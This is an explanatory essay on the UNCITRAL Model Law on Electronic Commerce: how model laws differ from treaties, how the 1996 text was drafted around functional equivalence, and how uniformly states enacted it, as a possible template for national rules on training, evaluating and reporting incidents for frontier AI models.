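# The UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce as a Template for AI Rules

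## What a model law is and how it differs from a treaty

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce is a text written in the form of a statute, which a United Nations commission adopted on 12 June 1996 as a pattern for national legislatures. It binds no state. A parliament may enact all seventeen articles, rewrite them, adopt only some of them or ignore them. The drafters wanted to remove the obstacle created by older statutes that required a "writing", a "signature" or an "original", requirements that the parties to a contract could not waive. Their solution, as UNCITRAL summarises it, was to let an electronic message meet such a requirement whenever it serves the same purposes as the paper did, a principle called functional equivalence. Legislatures in 88 states have since enacted laws based on the text or influenced by it.

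Many legislatures are again writing rules for one technology, this time the most capable AI models, and the 1996 Model Law is an obvious precedent to examine. Whether it is a good one depends first on what model laws and treaties can each do that the other cannot.

### How UNCITRAL makes a text

The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) in December 1966 to make the trade laws of different countries more alike. It began with 29 member states and has had 70 since 2022. The Assembly elects them for six-year terms from five regional groups. According to its website, UNCITRAL works on the law that applies to private parties in a cross-border deal, such as a buyer and a seller, and does not handle disputes between states over import quotas or dumping.

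UNCITRAL (2007) describes three levels of work in a guide to its methods. The secretariat, an office of lawyers in Vienna that had fourteen legal posts in 2006, writes studies and early drafts. A working group open to every member state meets once or twice a year to negotiate the substance. The Commission meets once a year to finish and adopt texts. Non-member states, trade bodies and other organisations attend as observers. By tradition, delegates do not vote. They try to meet every concern raised, but no single state can veto the prevailing view.

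The secretariat generally sends a finished draft to governments for comment before the Commission considers it, a practice that began with the draft of the 1996 Model Law. The Commission then adopts the text, and the UN General Assembly endorses it. The Assembly endorsed the 1996 Model Law six months after the Commission adopted it, in the resolution *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996), which passed without a vote. The resolution recommends that all states "give favourable consideration" to the text when they enact or revise their laws. The international process ends with this endorsement, without a diplomatic conference or signing ceremony.

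A treaty prepared by the Commission takes more steps to adopt than a model law. The Commission can only approve a draft, which it sends to the General Assembly. The Assembly then either calls a conference of governments to adopt the treaty or, as has become usual, adopts it itself.

### The same steps under a treaty and a model law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty largely as a written agreement between states, governed by international law (article 2). "Convention" is a common name for a treaty with many parties. UNCITRAL's newest treaty is the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents* (2025), or Accra Convention. It covers documents that entitle their holder to claim goods in transit, so that a trader can sell a cargo or borrow against it while it is still on a train.

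China launched the project that led to the Accra convention on negotiable cargo documents in 2019, according to UN News (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted the text in December 2025. China Daily's *China, 25 other countries sign UN convention on negotiable cargo documents* (2026) reports that the first 26 states signed it on 26 October 2026. Signing did not bind them to the convention. A state becomes a party only by a further act such as ratification, in which it deposits a formal instrument of consent with the UN Secretary-General. Many governments need approval at home before they can do that, and some also need a domestic statute to give the treaty force in their own courts, so a treaty may still have to go through parliament.

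A model law has no signatories. A state consents to it only by enacting a statute, which UNCITRAL compares to any other bill that a parliament passes. The government does not have to notify anyone of the enactment. UNCITRAL keeps lists of enactments, but they cover only the laws that have come to the secretariat's attention, and it labels its list for the arbitration model law "only indicative".

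A state that objects to one article of a treaty can make a reservation when it joins, declaring that the article will not apply to it or will apply only in part. But negotiators can restrict or forbid reservations, and they have done so in most UNCITRAL conventions. The Accra Convention permits only one reservation, for certain documents covering carriage wholly by sea where another convention already governs the contract.

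A legislature enacting a model law needs no permission to change its text. The 1996 Model Law even leaves room for local exceptions. In the edition that UNCITRAL (1999) published, the articles on writing, signature and originals each end with a blank list where the enacting state can enter cases to which the article does not apply. UNCITRAL asks states to change as little as they can but cannot require this. Legislatures have made relatively few changes to the 1985 model law on arbitration, whose articles depend on one another. They have changed the 1996 Model Law more freely, keeping its principles but altering both the drafting and the choice of provisions. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes the resulting national laws as similar in structure and content, although not identical.

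A treaty usually takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it. The Accra Convention enters into force 180 days after the tenth ratification, while other UNCITRAL conventions have required as few as three or as many as twenty. Some conventions never enter into force. UNCITRAL (2026) listed four of its twelve conventions as not yet in force on 1 September, the oldest being a 1988 convention on bills of exchange. The United States, Canada and Russia have signed that convention but not ratified it.

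An enacted model law takes effect on the date set by the enacting statute, regardless of how many other states have acted. If nine states enacted a model law, courts in each could apply it, whereas nine ratifications of the Accra Convention would not bring it into force anywhere. But requiring a minimum number of ratifications means that the first states to ratify know they will not be bound alone, an assurance that the first states to enact a model law do not have.

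Once a treaty is in force, breaking it is a wrong against the other parties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention deals with material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties may then agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend it between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every other party, as cheating on a disarmament pact might, each of them may suspend its own performance. These powers let states stop cooperating but do not force the offender to comply, and the Accra Convention, for one, sets up no court or inspectorate of its own.

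A model law creates no obligations between states, so other states have no grounds to complain if a parliament enacts the text and later removes its main provisions. Only a litigant in that country's courts can invoke the statute, and only while it is in force. A state can leave a treaty, but doing so takes time. A party to the Accra Convention, for example, must give notice and stays bound for another 365 days.

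Any party to the Accra Convention may propose an amendment. If a third of the parties say within 120 days that they favour a conference, the Secretary-General convenes one. The conference seeks consensus, but if that fails, it can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The amendment then needs ten ratifications of its own, and it binds only the states that have accepted it.

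The Commission can revise a model law at one annual session. It revised the arbitration text in July 2026, according to UNCITRAL's announcement at the close of that session. A larger revision is under way for electronic commerce, and UNCITRAL (2026) has begun compiling the 1996 Model Law and its successors into a single text. But revising a model law does not change the statutes that states have already based on it. The list of states that have enacted the arbitration text still shows Zimbabwe with a 1996 law and no mark for the amendments that the Commission adopted in 2006. Model laws and treaties can therefore both leave different states on different versions, but a treaty's depositary at least holds an exact record of what each state has accepted.

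Because of these differences, UNCITRAL recommends a convention where states want a high degree of uniformity, so that a lawyer in one country need not research the law of another. It recommends a model law where legislatures will want to adjust the text to local conditions, or where strict uniformity is unnecessary. Negotiators also find a model law easier to agree on, because a country whose delegation loses an argument in Vienna can still enact the provision it wanted. This freedom to change the text also makes the result uncertain.

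Federations have long used a domestic counterpart to the model law, the uniform act, which a drafting body prepares for the states or provinces of one country. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, writes these acts, and each state legislature decides whether to adopt them. Jurisdictions within a federation can also enact a model law. UNCITRAL lists Canada among the countries that have enacted the 1996 Model Law, but notes that only some of its jurisdictions have done so. A federal legislature can, within its powers, displace state or provincial laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, whereas no legislature stands above the countries that enact a UNCITRAL text.

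### Three ways for laws to be alike

Each legislature can alter a model text, so the number of enactments is poor evidence of how similar the resulting laws are. It helps to measure convergence, the growing similarity of laws, by wording, legal effect and practice. Two laws are similar in wording if their texts closely match, in legal effect if courts and authorities in both countries would decide the same case the same way, and in practice if the people under them behave alike.

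Two countries can enact the same model law provision word for word and still differ in practice and in legal effect. Under article 7 of the 1996 Model Law, an electronic signature suffices if the method identifies the signer, shows the signer's approval, and is as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose. If two countries adopted this text, banks in the first might accept loan agreements signed on a screen, while banks in the second might still require handwritten signatures because no court had ruled on the question and their lawyers were nervous. If a court in the second country then held that only a certified digital signature is reliable enough for a loan, the legal effect of the two statutes would differ too.

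UNCITRAL has two tools to discourage courts in different countries from interpreting the Model Law differently. Article 3 of the 1996 text directs anyone interpreting it to consider its international origin and the need for uniform application. Since 1988 the Commission has also run CLOUT, a system in which national correspondents collect and summarise court decisions on UNCITRAL texts so that judges elsewhere can read them. Both tools are aimed at judges, who remain free to disagree with foreign decisions, so neither does much to reassure a bank worried about these differences.

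Differently worded laws can also lead to the same practice. A company that operates in two countries may adopt one procedure that satisfies the stricter law and use it in both.

### The AI rules at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Developers need to be able to check before they start work whether a statute will cover a model, but nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet. Lawmakers have therefore usually relied on a compute threshold, which is the number of computing operations in training above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate this figure in advance as roughly six times the number of parameters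 (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold.

Three families of rule apply to such models, or might:

- **Training rules** govern how a developer may build a model. The milder ones require notice to an authority before a large training run, or protection of the model against theft. The severest would cap the size of a run or forbid it.
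- **Evaluation rules** require tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A legislature has to settle who runs the tests, by what methods, and what a developer must do after a bad result.
- **Incident rules** oblige a developer to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong, for example when a model causes grave harm or somebody steals it. They can differ over what counts as an incident, who receives the report and how soon.

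All three differ in subject from the 1996 Model Law, which mostly determines whether a message or contract is valid between two traders. Under these rules, an AI developer owes duties to a regulator. The 1996 Model Law is relevant here for its form, so UNCITRAL would not have to write a text on AI itself, although it has moved towards public law before with model laws on government procurement.

The question is whether a text that binds no state could make national rules on training frontier models, evaluating them and reporting incidents similar enough to matter, in practice as well as in wording. One answer is that a model law could do this if legislatures enacted it. Another is that these rules need a binding treaty. A third is that no international text is necessary, because legislatures will copy from one another.

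## How the 1996 Model Law was drafted

### The obstacle in national law

By the mid-1980s companies were sending orders and invoices from one computer to another in an agreed format, a practice known as electronic data interchange, or EDI. This was risky because national laws might make a contract unenforceable unless the parties had put it in writing and signed it, or require an exporter to present an original certificate. An electronic message might not meet these requirements, since it had no handwritten signature and the recipient only received a copy.

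Legislatures had reasons for requiring documents to be in writing. UNCITRAL's Guide to Enactment, the commentary that accompanies the 1996 Model Law, lists eleven purposes that a writing can serve. Several concern proof, such as keeping a record that stays the same over time. Others protect people, since putting a promise on paper makes them notice that they are binding themselves. A writing also gives tax authorities and auditors something they can inspect later.

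Many traders signed interchange agreements, in which they agreed to treat electronic messages as written and signed. But these private agreements could not override mandatory statutes or settle the rights of third parties, and it was unclear how much weight a court would give them. In 1991 the UNCITRAL secretariat examined the standard agreements then available and found that they were often incomplete and incompatible with one another. A survey by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, cited by UNCTAD, confirmed that the existing international rules on trade transactions did not, on the whole, accommodate electronic data interchange (EDI) satisfactorily.

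### From a recommendation to a model law

In 1985 UNCITRAL's secretariat reported that computer records caused fewer problems as evidence in court than it had expected, and that requirements for paper and signatures were the more serious obstacle. UNCITRAL first took a weaker step than drafting a model law and recommended that governments review those requirements with the aim of allowing electronic alternatives. The UN General Assembly endorsed this recommendation that December.

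Little happened in response to the recommendation. In a letter to the secretariat, the Norwegian Committee on Trade Procedures suggested that this was because the recommendation advised governments to update their laws but didn't indicate how. UNCITRAL describes its later decision to write model legislation as a consequence of this experience. Both texts were non-binding and covered the same subject, but only the model law gave parliaments an article they could copy. Their effects can be compared only roughly, because the internet spread in the intervening years and gave legislatures a much stronger reason to act.

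The Commission decided to draft legal rules seven years after the recommendation. In 1991 the secretariat proposed a standard communication agreement for traders. The Commission thought this premature and asked its working group on international payments to consider whether legislation was needed. The group recommended uniform legal rules, and in 1992 the Commission asked the group to draft them and renamed it the Working Group on Electronic Data Interchange.

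At that stage the group chose to leave the form of the rules open. Its members wanted the certainty of a detailed uniform law but thought it was too early to legislate on some points, including the rules of evidence. The secretariat had seen a need for statutes, based on either a model law or a convention, for people outside a contract. UNCITRAL's list of the group's papers shows that at its two 1993 sessions the group worked from drafts of "uniform rules", a name that would have suited either a model law or a convention. The group then decided to write the rules as statutory provisions, according to a 1994 UNCITRAL agenda paper.

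Delegates then argued about what to call the text. Some doubted that "model law" was the right name, because the provisions would amend rules scattered through many statutes and a parliament might never enact them together. For a time the group preferred "model statutory provisions". It went back to "model law" in 1994, when most delegates felt that the other name left the text's legal nature unclear and that the articles had become a balanced set that a parliament could pass as a single act.

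UNCITRAL gives no reason in the Guide's history of the text for not drafting a convention, but the drafting suggests some. The obstacles were in domestic statutes, which differed from country to country and which each parliament would have to amend in its own way. The drafters also wanted the rules to cover domestic messages, since they thought it hard to separate these from international ones and feared that having two regimes would obstruct trade. Trade conventions usually cover only cross-border dealings. UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications, for example, applies only where the parties have their places of business in different states. The group also wanted to leave room for national exceptions. All of this favours a model law, but inferring UNCITRAL's reasons from the result does not show that delegates ever weighed a convention and rejected it.

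Older conventions also contained writing requirements, and amending them would have meant negotiating a protocol to each. UNCITRAL suggested that states which had joined such a convention could avoid this by using the Model Law to interpret the convention.

The Commission nearly finished the text in 1995, when it adopted articles 1 and 3 to 11 and then ran out of time. It completed the work in 1996, after the working group had added a short second part on the carriage of goods.

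### Replacing paper by its functions

The drafters considered widening the definition of "writing" to include electronic messages, which would have been the simplest solution. Earlier texts had done this, including UNCITRAL's own 1985 model law on arbitration. The drafters chose a different method because they wanted states to be able to accept new technology without abolishing their paper requirements or disturbing the legal ideas behind them. They also thought it wrong to declare that an electronic message was a paper document. A person can read paper unaided, for example, but needs a screen or a printer to read a computer file.

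Under functional equivalence, the drafter takes an existing paper requirement, works out its purposes, and turns the basic ones into conditions for an electronic message to meet. This let the drafters account for the different grades of paper requirement. An unsigned note gives less assurance than a signed one, and a signed note gives less than a signed original or a document that an official has authenticated. If the law had simply treated every electronic message as a "writing", it would not have covered the higher grades.

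Article 7, on signatures, shows the method most fully. A handwritten signature identifies a person, provides some certainty that the person took part in signing, and connects them with the document's content. Depending on the document, it may also show that the signer meant to be bound by a contract, or was in a certain place at a certain time. UNCITRAL treated two of these functions as basic: identifying the author and confirming that the author approved the content.

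Under article 7, a signing method must identify the signer and indicate their approval of the message's content. It must also be as reliable as was appropriate for the message's purpose, given all the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. The article does not mention passwords, encryption or any other technique.

### One emailed order

Suppose a hotel manager emails a furniture maker an order for 200 chairs at $60 each and types her name at the bottom. A national statute makes any sale of goods above $5,000 unenforceable unless the buyer has signed a written order. The hotel changes its mind, refuses delivery of the $12,000 worth of chairs and argues that it never signed anything. The country has enacted articles 5 to 7 of the Model Law without changes.

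The hotel cannot win merely by pointing out that the order was an email, because article 5 rules out that argument. The order also counts as written under article 6, since the furniture maker can open the message again and read it. It passes the first part of the signature test because the hotel's email address and the typed name identify the manager, and the position of the name, below the order, indicates that she approved it.

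On the second part, a court has to decide whether a typed name was reliable enough for a purchase like this. The Guide lists fourteen factors, including the size and kind of transaction, how often such transactions take place, the customs of the trade, and the availability and cost of other methods of identification. If the hotel has ordered this way for years and the rest of the trade does the same, the court will probably find that the hotel signed. The country's practice with paper also matters, because courts in some countries may accept a typewritten name or even a printed letterhead as the signature on a contract of sale. Requiring more of an email there would go against UNCITRAL's position that electronic traders should not face stricter standards than traders who use paper.

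Now suppose the order is the first between the two firms, is worth $2 million and comes from a free webmail account, and the seller could cheaply have asked for something more secure. The typed name still identifies somebody and indicates approval, but a court might well decide that it was not reliable enough. An earlier agreement to accept typed names would help the seller but not settle the question, because the drafters did not regard such an agreement as conclusive evidence of reliability.

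Even if the furniture maker wins on the signature, the court must still apply the country's ordinary law to decide whether the manager had authority to buy and whether the parties had agreed on terms. If the hotel claims that somebody else sent the email, article 13 has separate rules for deciding whose message it was.

### Writings and originals

Article 6 is much easier to satisfy than article 7. A message counts as a writing if the information in it "is accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference", and no reliability test applies. "Accessible" implies that someone must keep the software needed to read the file, and "usable" covers processing by a computer as well as reading by a person. The drafters rejected "durability" and "non-alterability" as too harsh, and "readability" as too subjective.

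The drafters set a low standard for what counts as a writing because the law on paper documents does the same. Some legal systems accept a note in pencil as a writing, although anyone could erase it. A forged letter is also a writing, because whether a document is genuine and how much it proves are separate questions.

Article 8 of the Model Law lets an electronic message count as an original if there is a reliable assurance that the information has remained complete and unaltered since it was first generated in its final form. Endorsements and the changes that normally occur when computers send, store or display a file do not count as alterations. Where the law requires someone to present the information, it must also be possible to display it. The drafters concentrated on integrity because defining an original as the first physical medium to carry the information would have excluded every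 electronic message. Sellers still need to present originals of documents such as inspection reports, insurance certificates and certificates of weight, and buyers insist on originals mainly because alterations are hard to detect in a copy.

If an inspector emails a report on a cargo of wheat as an ordinary text file, which any trader along the chain could edit without leaving a trace, the file satisfies article 6. But it would probably fail article 8 unless something, such as a sealed copy held by the inspector, gave a reliable assurance that nobody had changed the figures. If the inspector first wrote the report on paper and scanned it later, the assurance must cover the whole period since the paper version was written.

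Functional equivalence, the idea for which the Model Law is best known, governs only articles 6 to 8. UNCITRAL states this limit in the Guide and gives article 10, on storing records, as an example of an article drafted differently. Other articles contain ordinary rules and presumptions for electronic trade, such as article 15 on when and where a message arrives.

The drafters chose three requirements whose purposes lawyers already understood. According to UNCITRAL (2025), a 2017 model law extended their method, functional equivalence, to possession, so that one person's exclusive control of an electronic record could replace holding a paper bill of lading (the carrier's receipt, which entitles its holder to claim the goods). But UNCITRAL abandoned the method in a 2022 provision on proving the identity of a website and in its 2024 model law on automated contracting, because some features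 of electronic communication have no counterpart on paper. Functional equivalence needs an older requirement to start from, which limits its use for new subjects, including AI.

### Making the text easy to enact

A legislature takes little risk in enacting article 5. It prohibits denying legal effect to information solely because it is electronic, so every other objection still applies. A judge can still refuse to enforce an emailed contract because it is forged or has an illegal purpose. Article 5 *bis*, which the Commission added in 1998, applies the same principle to terms that a message only refers to, for instance through a link to the seller's standard conditions. It does not change national rules that protect consumers from such terms.

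The drafters included blank lists in the articles on writing, signature and originals, where states could add exceptions, to make the Model Law more acceptable. A government could then resolve an objection to one point without abandoning the whole bill. For example, a state might want to keep a paper requirement for warnings on dangerous products, or it might be party to the 1931 Geneva convention that requires cheques to be in writing, which it could not change by passing a statute. UNCITRAL warns that long lists of exceptions would defeat the Model Law's purpose, but the articles set no limit on them.

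Companies that already had interchange agreements could largely keep them. Article 4 allows parties to vary the rules in the chapter on communication, which covers matters such as forming contracts and acknowledging receipt. It gives no such general freedom over articles 5 to 10, because those articles create exceptions to requirements that usually reflect public policy, and the drafters did not want to suggest that companies could agree to set public policy aside. If national law already lets parties modify a requirement, they keep that right. The boundary is still not entirely clear, and UNCITRAL acknowledged in its 2025 review that nobody had fully explored how party autonomy interacts with the rules on functional equivalence.

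The drafters took article 3, which directs courts to consider the text's international origin, from the UN's 1980 convention on the sale of goods. They hoped it would keep judges from interpreting the statute only through local legal concepts. The article also directs courts to fill gaps by applying the general principles behind the text, and the Guide lists several, including the promotion of uniform law and support for commercial practice. These principles would give a judge in the furniture case some reason to recognise the order, but they do not settle whether a typed name is reliable enough for a $12,000 purchase of chairs.

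UNCITRAL also kept the statute short by leaving out technical detail. It called the Model Law a "framework" and expected states to add regulations suited to their own circumstances. Ministries can often change regulations without going back to parliament, which is useful when technology moves quickly. But two countries with identical statutes can issue quite different regulations under them, and UNCITRAL could only ask states to preserve the Model Law's flexibility in their regulations.

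The drafters assumed throughout that the Guide would accompany the text, and they moved some points into it that they did not want to settle in an article. For example, the United Nations report on the Commission's 1996 session describes a draft provision on acknowledging messages that mentioned technical standards and gave an illustration in brackets, standards for checking that a message's contents were intact. Delegates agreed that the illustration belonged in the Guide. Decisions like this left less text to negotiate and less for a parliament to object to. But parliaments enact the articles and not the commentary, so the Guide's fourteen factors for judging a signature guide a court only if the legislature copies them into its statute or the judge chooses to look them up.

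### The price of a flexible test

The furniture maker wants to know before it ships the chairs whether it has a signed order. Under article 7, it may find out only afterwards, from a judge. UNCITRAL (2026) confirms that the drafters intended courts to apply the reliability requirement after the fact, case by case.

This is awkward for a text meant to make national laws alike. Courts that apply article 7 faithfully can still disagree, as with the loan agreements signed on a screen. The fourteen factors do little to prevent this, because they are unranked and the last is "any other relevant factor". One court could stress the value of the chairs and another the custom of the trade.

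Delegates knew that loose standards could cause problems. At the 1996 session, some proposed that a sender should be able to insist on a particular form of acknowledgement if it was "not unreasonable in the circumstances". According to the United Nations report, others objected that a reasonableness test might introduce uncertainty and that recipients should not have to judge what was reasonable. The Commission adopted a version without the test. But it kept a "reasonable time" for sending an acknowledgement in the same article, although one delegation thought the phrase unclear. It also accepted the word "appropriate" in article 7.

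UNCITRAL acknowledges in the Guide that the drafters could have written a separate electronic equivalent for each type and level of signature, which would have made it more certain which methods the law would recognise. They decided against it because the idea of a signature is so closely tied to paper, and because fixed standards might have tied the law to the technology of the day. A 1996 statute that prescribed one form of encryption would have needed amendment as soon as something better replaced it, and every country that had copied the statute would have had to amend its own version.

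A flexible standard can remain usable as technology changes, which is a good reason to accept the uncertainty. But courts in different countries can still reach different judgments under it, and the list of factors and article 3 can only encourage them to agree.

UNCITRAL has since fixed the test in two later model laws, and both give the objection some support. The 2001 law on electronic signatures and the 2022 law on identity and trust services let an authority designate particular methods as reliable before anyone uses them. Courts then presume that a designated method is reliable. Traders can still use other methods and prove their reliability if a dispute arises. UNCITRAL explained in 2025 that this preserves flexibility while making the legal result more predictable.

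The other repair, in the 2005 convention, closed a gap in the wording of article 7. Suppose the hotel admits that its manager typed her name in the email and approved the order. On a literal reading, the hotel could still escape the contract by showing that a typed name was not an appropriately reliable method for a purchase of that size. Under the convention, a method also suffices if someone proves that it in fact identified the signer and indicated the signer's intention.

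These repairs left the texts expressing the same idea in different words, which UNCITRAL concedes may make the law less predictable and less uniform. Its secretariat is trying to remove the differences. The consolidated draft of May 2026 keeps "as reliable as appropriate" as the general test, adds proof in fact as an alternative, and retains advance designation for trust services, such as those that certify signatures. UNCITRAL has kept the formula through thirty years of new technology, but has repeatedly had to add ways to give traders more certainty.

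## How far the 1996 Model Law spread and how uniform the results are

### What the count of 88 states contains

UNCITRAL's public list of laws based on the 1996 Model Law, or influenced by it, covers 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. UNCTAD calls the text a great success as a basis for national reform. But the two totals count different things. A state counts once, even if only some of its territories have legislated, while every province or territory with its own statute adds to the number of jurisdictions. Sorted by who passed the law, the entries on UNCITRAL's list break down as follows:

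| Who passed the law | Entries |
|---|---|
| National legislatures | 85 |
| US states and territories, with the District of Columbia | 53 |
| Canadian provinces and territories | 13 |
| British overseas territories and Crown dependencies | 9 |
| Australian states and territories | 8 |
| Hong Kong and Macao | 2 |
| Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone | 1 |

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have no national entry. The UK is among the 88 states only because places such as Bermuda and Jersey have entries.

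The United States and Canada account for 66 of the 171 jurisdictions on UNCITRAL's list, or 39%. All 66 enacted a 1999 uniform act, either the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States or the Uniform Electronic Commerce Act in Canada. New York is the only US state missing from the list. UNCITRAL's notes describe both acts as "influenced by the Model Law and the principles on which it is based". UNCITRAL uses nearly the same words for Macao and for the national laws of Bangladesh, Jordan, Kuwait, Sierra Leone and Syria. In total, it describes 72 of the 171 entries only as influenced by the Model Law.

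Another note excludes "the provisions on certification and electronic signatures". It applies to 22 of the 85 national laws, including those of India, South Africa and Colombia. These countries may well have rules on signatures, but the note implies that those rules came from somewhere other than the 1996 text.

Several large economies, including Japan, Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, are not on UNCITRAL's list, and only four of the European Union's 27 members are (France, Ireland, Malta and Slovenia). Most of the absent countries still have laws on electronic transactions. In a 2020 survey, UNCTAD found that 81% of countries had such a law. If that share holds for the 195 states that UNCTAD's *Global Cyberlaw Tracker* covers, about 158 countries had one, 70 more than UNCITRAL lists.

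Some of those 70 followed other models, as EU members followed EU directives. Others may have used the Model Law without telling UNCITRAL, which describes its list as "only indicative" of the laws it knows about. In 2017, Lambert's *The U.N. Convention on Electronic Contracting* treated Malaysia's 2006 act as similar to the Model Law but outside the list. UNCITRAL now includes it. The count can therefore rise without any new legislation, when the secretariat learns of an older law.

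### One typed name under three laws

Legislatures copied the Model Law's basic rule almost word for word. Under article 5, nobody may deny information legal effect "solely on the grounds" that it is electronic. The US uniform act uses the wording "solely because it is in electronic form", and the Canadian one uses "solely by reason that it is in electronic form". Lambert compares these with the EU's E-commerce Directive of 2000, which forbids member states to deprive contracts of validity "on account of their having been made by electronic means". The rule is therefore shared by countries on and off the list of those that adopted the Model Law.

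The laws differ much more in the conditions they attach to it. The hotel manager ordered $12,000 worth of chairs by email and typed her name at the bottom. Suppose that Australia, California and Macao all required a signed order for such a sale. Under article 7 of the Model Law, her typed name would count as a signature if it was reliable enough for the purchase. All three places are on UNCITRAL's list, but their laws would treat her name differently.

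Australia's 1999 act followed article 7 closely and kept the phrase "as reliable as was appropriate". The furniture maker's chances there would be much the same as under the Model Law. A 2011 amendment added the 2005 convention's alternative, under which it is enough to prove that the name did in fact identify the manager and show her intention.

California enacted the US uniform act, under which an electronic signature satisfies a law that requires a signature, with no test of reliability. *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (Gabriel, 2000) explains that the seller would also have to show that the signature resulted from the manager's own act, which the seller may prove in any manner. The two firms must also have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from their conduct. The Model Law does not require such an agreement.

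Figueiredo's *The Influence of the Model Law on Electronic Commerce* compares Macao's Law 5/2005 with the UNCITRAL text article by article. The Macao law treats an electronic signature as equal to a handwritten one only if it is "qualified", meaning that it is based on a special certificate and the signer made it with a secure device. A name typed in an email does not qualify, so the furniture maker would lose in Macao. The email would carry some weight as evidence, but it would not count as a signed order.

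Macao also made the rule on writing stricter. An electronic document there counts as written only if someone can demonstrate its integrity, a condition close to the one UNCITRAL's drafters reserved for originals. Figueiredo, a lawyer in Macao's government, found that Law 5/2005 has no rules on originals, storing records, forming contracts or deciding who sent a message, but still concluded that many of the law's rules show the Model Law's influence and make laws more alike. That is a fair reading of the principles, but it would not help the furniture maker.

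China's law, which UNCITRAL lists without any qualifying note, also differs from the US act on when a message counts as the sender's. Suppose a former employee uses the hotel's ordering password to buy chairs. Under the Chinese rule that Lambert describes, a sender cannot deny having sent a message that a method it approved can verify, so the hotel may be bound by the order. Under the US act, the order is the hotel's only if it resulted from the hotel's own act, and the password check is just evidence of that. A court in Macao would have to apply ordinary law.

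### Why legislatures changed the text

Gabriel, who sat on the committee that drafted the US act, describes how the act came to differ from the Model Law. The committee considered covering every writing and signature, as draft statutes from Illinois and Oklahoma did, but many thought lawyers and legislators would oppose this, putting enactment at risk. Limiting the act to contracts would have made it less useful. The committee settled on an intermediate scope taken from the Model Law.

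Interest groups then asked for further changes. State agencies wanted to keep and accept electronic records, so the drafters added government transactions, which UNCITRAL had left out. They also provided for electronic promissory notes after what Gabriel calls a long and spirited debate. Some groups wanted to abolish the requirement to notarise certain documents, but the committee thought this was beyond its mandate and let notaries sign electronically instead. Gabriel thought the Model Law would accept a sufficiently reliable electronic document without a notary, but he doubted that every country would read it so broadly.

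The drafters who made these changes agreed with the Model Law's principles and adjusted it to suit their own institutions, as UNCITRAL had invited them to do.

### What comparative studies have found

The broadest provision-by-provision comparison is ICLRC's *End-to-End Trade Digitalisation* (2025). The ICLRC, a Russian non-profit research centre, asked legal experts to compare the law of twelve countries and the European Union with UNCITRAL's texts. For each provision, the experts reported whether the jurisdiction had fully adopted UNCITRAL's rule, had a different rule, or had no specific rule. UNCITRAL (2026) cites the research as a supporting study for its own review of its texts. On some of the subjects that the 1996 Model Law covers, the thirteen jurisdictions divided as follows:

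| Subject | UNCITRAL's rule | A different rule | No specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between technologies | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| What counts as a writing | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Reliability of a signature | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Meeting a signature requirement | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| When a message arrives | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Where a message is sent and received | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Only five of the thirteen have national or state laws on UNCITRAL's list: China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The figures are therefore more representative of large trading economies than of the countries that enacted the text. Like the statutes above, they show wide agreement on the principle but disagreement over the conditions. The ICLRC also found that most of these jurisdictions do not treat electronic and paper documents as equivalent by default.

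The experts' answers are judgments, and the ICLRC did not verify them systematically. The ICLRC concedes that the line between adopting UNCITRAL's rule and having a different one is vague. An expert might classify Macao's rule on writing either way, because it keeps the Model Law's approach but adds a condition.

In a 2008 study that Lambert summarises, Chris Connolly checked the laws of Southeast Asian countries for six provisions of UNCITRAL's 2005 convention, such as those on automated messages and input errors. Malaysia's law had all six, and the laws of Myanmar and the Philippines had five. UNCITRAL lists the Philippines as having enacted the Model Law but does not list Myanmar, so the list was a poor guide to what a statute contained. However, some of the six provisions were new in 2005, so the comparison is weak evidence of how faithfully each country had followed the 1996 text.

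### A treaty on the same subject

In November 2005, the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, which turned much of the Model Law into a treaty for cross-border contracts. The convention needed only three ratifications to enter into force, but did not do so until March 2013. According to UNCITRAL's status table, it has 21 parties. Ten of the 18 signatories, including China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, have never ratified it.

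By the dates on UNCITRAL's list, at least 62 states had national laws based on or influenced by the Model Law twenty years after its adoption, compared with 21 parties to the Convention at the same age. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Convention, because many countries had already dealt with the problem in their own laws by the time it arrived. Lambert suggests that governments may have thought the Convention superfluous because it resembled those laws so closely.

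More states have used the Convention as a second model law, by enacting its rules domestically, than have joined it as a treaty. On its Model Law list, UNCITRAL marks 34 states as having put the Convention's substantive provisions into domestic law. Of these, eight are parties to the Convention and 26 are not. Castellani, who works in UNCITRAL's secretariat, counted 16 parties and more than 20 states with the provisions in domestic law in *UNCITRAL texts on e-commerce* (2022).

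Australia is the clearest case. Its parliament amended the 1999 act in 2011 so that the country could join. By Lambert's count, eleven of the seventeen amendments were minor, such as new definitions and the removal of old notes. The government said it would accede once every state and territory had made the same changes. UNCITRAL's list shows that Queensland, the last of them, did so in 2013, yet Australia is still not a party.

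A state in Australia's position already applies the rules in its own courts. By joining, it would gain a promise from other parties to apply the same rules in theirs, but that promise is worth little because there are only 21 parties, and few are major trading partners. Lambert argues that Australia shows how easily other developed countries could join, but it equally shows that a government can do all the legal work and still see no urgent reason to ratify.

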